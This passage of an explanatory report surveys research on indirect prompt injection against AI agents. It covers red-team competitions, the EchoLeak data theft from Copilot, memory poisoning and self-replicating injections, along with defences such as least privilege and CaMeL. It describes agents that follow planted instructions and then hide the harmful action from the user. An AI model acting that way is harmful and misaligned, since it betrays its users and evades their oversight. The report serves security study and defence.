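The last row of the chat column includes a fourth goal, which participants attacked only through the chat. The gap is largest for actions, the category that includes Maria's case. But the settings and participants differed between the two columns, so planted text isn't necessarily five times as dangerous in general. The competition calculated its rates per user session, which probably explains why they are much higher than the success rate of individual attempts, about 3%.

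The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. With one attack per setting, the models broke the rules in 20% to 60% of the settings, depending on the model. With ten attacks per setting, most models broke the rules in close to 100% of them.

Gray Swan's next competition covered only planted text. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 of the attempts succeeded. To succeed, an attacker usually had to make the agent carry out a particular harmful action and then hide it from the user. In one setting, the attacker had to get an assistant that was checking for urgent email to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

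Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5% of attempts) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). Even so, at least one attack worked on Opus in 13 of the 37 settings that counted towards the results. Successful attacks on each model accumulated at a roughly steady rate throughout the competition.

Dziemian and colleagues call their figures an upper bound on how often a single planted text works, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which command they needed to trigger. A real attacker would usually have to guess. But the figures understate how often models took the harmful action, because they count only the attempts in which the model also hid it. Gemini took the action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in roughly half of those. Maria would lose her payroll file either way, though she might be able to warn her staff if the attack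 was visible.

The successful texts transferred between models far better than GCG strings do. The 44 selected attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Transfer in the opposite direction was poor, and none of the attacks that had succeeded against the open model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. One template, based on the claim that the model was inside a simulation, worked with minor changes in 21 settings and on nine models.

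More capable models had been easier to attack in AgentDojo's first tests, but this was no longer the case. The correlation between a model's score on difficult science questions and the success rate of attacks against it was −0.31, which is weak and could be due to chance. Robustness depended more on which company had trained the model.

### Repeated attempts and newer tests

A low attack success rate per attempt can be misleading when an attacker can try again. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent, tested against an automated attacker built by Gray Swan. The attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

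If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, the rates would be

1 − 0.953¹⁰ ≈ 38% with ten attempts, and 1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99% with a hundred

The measured rate is close to the first number and far below the second. Some situations were apparently easy to attack and others very hard, so extra attempts raised the success rate less and less. Still, 63% is a poor result for an agent with access to a company's code if an attacker can make a hundred attempts.

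Models with similar average results can also have opposite weaknesses. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) set three models against each other as attackers and defenders in 945 contests. Attacks succeeded 7.9% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and 9.5% against GPT-5.4, a difference that could easily be chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 16.8% of its contests. The researchers then repeated two of the tests with more contests.

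| Task for the defending model | Attacks that beat Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a secret from earlier in the session | 30 of 60 | 6 of 60 | 3 of 60 |
| Reject a false claim of authority | 0 of 60 | 1 of 60 | 26 of 60 |

In the second test, an author slipped a forged change to a reviewer's score into a reply to the reviewers, and Gemini accepted it. A company that chose Opus for its good average would have a serious problem if its agent had to keep secrets.

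*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark published in October, found that attacks can reduce the share of users' tasks an agent completes, which attack success rates don't measure. Across the models tested, a language-model judge counted 19.6% of attacked runs as compromised, while a rule-based check counted 15.4%. Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the more resistant models, at 8.4%, but it completed only 52.6% of its users' tasks under attack, down from 75.0% without one. An attacker may therefore be able to stop an agent from working without getting it to follow the attacker's instructions.

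Most tests try to make the agent do something unrelated to the user's request, and a model can pass them by learning to reject obvious changes of subject. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Task, Off Track*, tested attacks that stay close to the task. They started from a correct answer and looked for

near targets = outcomes similar to the correct one ∩ outcomes that are wrong or harmful

For example, a user asks for an announcement of a workshop that starts at 10 a.m., and a planted instruction changes the time to 11 a.m. but leaves everything else correct. In a harmful version, the announcement is accurate but also includes the organiser's private phone number.

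Gong and colleagues gave each attack method three tries per task and did not count errors that the model also made without an attack. On all seven models, attacks with near targets succeeded more often than attacks with ordinary fixed targets, in both language tasks and agent tasks. For Meta-SecAlign-70B, which Meta trained to resist prompt injection, the attack success rate in language tasks was 3.2% with fixed targets, 18.4% with harmful near targets and 36.7% with incorrect near targets. The harm from an incorrect output depends on the task, since a wrong starting time is less serious than a stolen file but a wrong account number could be more serious.

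Some agents keep notes between sessions, so a planted instruction can outlast the conversation. Greshake and colleagues foresaw this in 2023, and *Bad Memory* (2026) tested it with instructions hidden in the files that agents use as memory. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised an instruction to favour a particular brand and refused to follow it, but left the user to decide whether to delete it, so the instruction stayed in memory for later sessions. In another test, GPT-5.2 never carried out the unauthorised tool use, but it moved the planted text to a different file without identifying it as malicious. Both results would have counted as successes in a test that ended with the first session.

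### Incidents with real products

The experiments above took place in simulated settings. The best-documented attack on a real product is EchoLeak, which affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can draw on a company's email and documents. *EchoLeak* (2025) describes how an outsider could steal data from a Copilot session by emailing the victim, who didn't have to click on anything.

The attack got past several defences in turn. The email evaded Microsoft's classifier for prompt injections. Copilot then put private information into a web address in its reply. Microsoft's software normally removed suspicious links, but missed this one because of how the attackers had formatted it. The address pointed to an image, so the user's software tried to load it automatically, and the request contained the private information. A security rule allowed such requests only to approved sites, so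 the attack used an approved Microsoft service to fetch the attackers' address.

Researchers at the security company Aim Labs found the flaw and reported it privately, and Microsoft fixed it before the details became public. Analyses in June 2025 found no sign that criminals had used it, so EchoLeak was a demonstration. It relied on an ordinary written email and a chain of weaknesses in the surrounding software, and did not need an optimised suffix. A stricter rule about loading images would have stopped the theft even after Copilot had followed the email's instructions.

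More demonstrations followed in 2026. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that four research teams had broken AI agents in four different ways within ten days. Their targets included Anthropic's browser agent, Claude for Chrome. One attack worked by poisoning an agent's memory. The same month, Fadilpašić (2026) described in *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* a flaw that could have let an attacker create malicious agents with one phishing link. A phishing link has to deceive a person, so this case may have had little to do with prompt injection.

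The clearest sign of real attackers comes from the security company Zscaler, which found websites with hidden text meant to push AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments, as Mascellino (2026) reported in July in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. The websites show that someone was trying to steal money this way, but not that any agent paid. In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools for attacking agents with planted text, so the number of attempts will probably grow.

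In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red, its internal automated system for attacking its own models, had found self-replicating prompt injections in simulation. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that agents copied the planted text into their own emails and files, where other agents could read it. Greshake and colleagues had described this kind of worm three years earlier. OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulated tools and plans to train future models not to copy such text.

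We can't tell from these incidents how common successful attacks are. Companies learn about demonstrations because researchers report them, but thieves have good reason to keep quiet, and victims have little to report when an agent hides what it did.

### Limiting what an agent can do

If an email can fool the model, the safest course is to limit what the model can do. Security engineers call this least privilege, which means giving each program only the access its task requires.

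Debenedetti and colleagues tested a simple version in AgentDojo. Before reading any outside text, the model chose the tools it needed for the user's request, and the software removed the rest. This cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o to 7.5%. It worked well because many user tasks only involved reading, while the attacker usually needed to send or change something. In Maria's case, the assistant could not send the payroll file while summarising her mail.

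The method cannot stop an attack that needs only the tools required for the user's task, which was the case in 17% of the tests. If Maria had asked her assistant to answer her mail, for example, it would have needed to send messages. A model also cannot choose its tools in advance if it has to read an email to find out what the task is. Debenedetti and colleagues add that an attacker could plant text instructing an agent to wait until the user makes a request that makes the tools needed for the attack available again.

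David C recommends a stricter rule in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a blog post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Under this rule, a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. A stranger can't open Maria's files, so an assistant that has just read a stranger's email shouldn't be able to open them either. The machine-checked guarantee in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* rests on a similar idea. The rule is easy to enforce, but it prevents much of what people want from an assistant, such as finding the invoice a customer has asked about.

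With human confirmation, the agent keeps its tools but asks the user before taking risky actions. This would probably have protected Maria, who would have wondered why a summary required sending the payroll file. It is weaker when the harmful action looks like the one the user asked for. In the false-bill attack, GPT-5 flagged the account number as odd and asked for confirmation, but it still used the attacker's details. A busy user might well approve. The software should therefore show the exact recipient, amount and files, since an agent that has obeyed a planted instruction may describe its action misleadingly. People who must approve dozens of harmless actions a day also tend to stop reading the requests, so a product can't ask about everything.

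CaMeL, which Debenedetti and other researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, separates control of the task from untrusted data. It plans the task from the user's request alone. Text that the system reads later can supply information for a step, such as a date or an address, but can't add a step. The system also tracks where each piece of information came from, so a rule can stop private data from going to a recipient named in a stranger's email.

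For Maria's request, the plan would be to read the new messages and write a summary. Nothing written in the hostile email about payroll files could add a search or a message to that plan. Because this protection doesn't depend on the model recognising the attack, it can come with a guarantee, which detectors and training can't offer. The guarantee holds only if the software enforcing the plan has no faults and someone has written the right rules about where data may go.

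It also doesn't protect against false information. Debenedetti and colleagues had already noted in *AgentDojo* that isolating the model that reads outside text wouldn't help if a hotel's listing persuaded that model to recommend the hotel. The altered starting time in Gong and colleagues' example is the same problem, because the announcement is wrong even though the plan runs exactly as intended.

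Fixing the plan in advance makes an agent less useful, as the tests in *AutoDojo* showed. A plan made in advance suits a request such as "email me the total of these three invoices", but it works much less well for a request to do everything on a shared to-do list, because the steps are in the text that the system isn't supposed to obey. Companies that sell agents as all-purpose assistants will find that restriction hard to accept.

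### Can anyone solve prompt injection?

David C argues that the name "prompt injection" encourages false hope by suggesting a likeness to SQL injection, an older attack on databases that has a proper fix. A program can send the command and the data separately, so the database never treats the data as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token from all the text so far. He therefore thinks that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and that a language model may be a bad choice for a system where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

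He advises developers to rely mainly on safeguards outside the model that limit its actions, and to distrust any product that claims to stop prompt injection completely. He also recommends recording failed commands, since attackers usually need several attempts to succeed. Ariel Fogel of OWASP, which publishes security guidance for software developers, similarly called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" in June (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

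OpenAI's own figures also show that the problem isn't solved. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, October 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol model resisted 99.99% of direct attempts to override its instructions but only 97.13% of indirect ones. The model therefore failed against about one indirect attempt in 35, and because this result comes from OpenAI's own tests, an attacker who adapts might do better.

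OpenAI and the NCSC differ more in what they are prepared to build on such a model. OpenAI sells Dots, agents that run all the time, each with its own computer and access to the apps the user connects. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes rules that users can set for their agents and a separate check before an agent acts. Both fit the NCSC's advice to limit actions, but if the check is done by a second language model that reads the same hostile email as the agent, the email may fool it too. A rule in ordinary code that blocks payments to new recipients doesn't have that weakness.

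A user who connects an email account to such an agent may give it private data, text from strangers and a way to send information out, the combination that put Maria at risk.

If many people use the same agent, an attacker doesn't need a high success rate. If a hostile message reached one million agents and it worked on only one in a thousand, the attacker would still have a thousand victims. The attacker would also need only one text that works often enough, and could test it beforehand on their own agent.
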